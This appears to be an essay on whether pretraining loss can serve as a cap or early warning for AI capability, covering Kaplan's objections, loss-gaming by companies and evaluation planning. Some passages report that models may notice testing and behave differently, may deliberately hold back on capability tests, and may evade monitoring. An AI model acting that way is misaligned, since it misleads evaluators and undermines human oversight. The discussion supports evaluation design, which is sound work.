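A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is much more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. At 15.5 points a year, that rise is about eight months of progress that loss did not reflect.

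Loss can also fall faster without a matching speedup in capability. 凤凰网 cites a November 24 analysis in which METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in its models' capability index. A forecaster using only the loss curve would have expected a much larger gain in capability.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business. They could change how they end pretraining, for example, and recover the lost ability later. Customers don't pay for low loss, but they would notice if a company made its finished models worse to stay under a limit on a capability index. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that assigns zero probability to the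 letter Z. Its perplexity, another way to express loss, would be infinite on any text containing that letter. Auditors would catch that trick easily, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary research.

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which he considers less safe. Anthropic scored four related models for misaligned behavior in automated tests, and the larger ones showed less of it, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which may have improved its score. Kaplan calls the result preliminary.

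Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding other measures, instead of relying on a single cap. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists three: an overall capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded outside auditors would check the results on models that the public can't use.

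For planning tests, using both loss and the score after reinforcement learning is better than using either alone. Testers can start preparing when loss falls, then use the score to see what they have to deal with. But falling loss won't give early warning of models that improve mainly through reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress. The proposal also needs hard tests of monitor evasion and research ability, which require as much lead time and human work as any other long task.

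Larsen and colleagues think that a limit on loss would do more good than harm, but they worry that companies would go on discovering better algorithms that they weren't allowed to use. If someone then lifted or broke the limit, capability could rise quickly to close to the old trend. Planners shouldn't assume that a pause in published results gives test builders the same number of extra months. If a company keeps improving its methods during a six-month pause, the first model afterwards may be nearly as strong as if there had been no pause, so the tests need to be hard enough for that model.

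### When the forecast and the test disagree

A company can use a forecast to decide when to test and how hard the tasks should be, but not to clear a model for release. The trend is an average over many skills, so a model exactly on it may still have made a large jump in one of them. Mythos Preview, for instance, had a separate lead in cybersecurity.

An on-trend result isn't reassuring in itself. If the danger level is 160 hours and the frontier is at 40, models that stay on the current trend will reach it in about seven months. METR based its favorable conclusion about Codex-Max on how far the model was below the dangerous range, and used the on-trend result mainly to support the projection.

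Results far below the forecast also deserve attention. METR's *Progress Report* warns that AI systems typically know when they are being tested and can behave differently, and that capable models may hold back on tests of ability. If a model scores two doublings below the trend on a dangerous skill but on trend everywhere else, testers should check its reasoning and try harder to draw out the skill before accepting the low score.

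Publishing the level that triggers action also gives companies a reason to aim for one side of it. On a benchmark they use for advertising, they gain from training on similar tasks, which makes the model look more capable than it is. On a test that could delay a release, they gain from a low score. Keeping some tasks private helps prevent inflated scores, and outside auditors with access to the training process help detect deliberately low ones. Builders of a new suite should set aside the private tasks before publishing anything, because they can't make a task secret again once models have trained on it.
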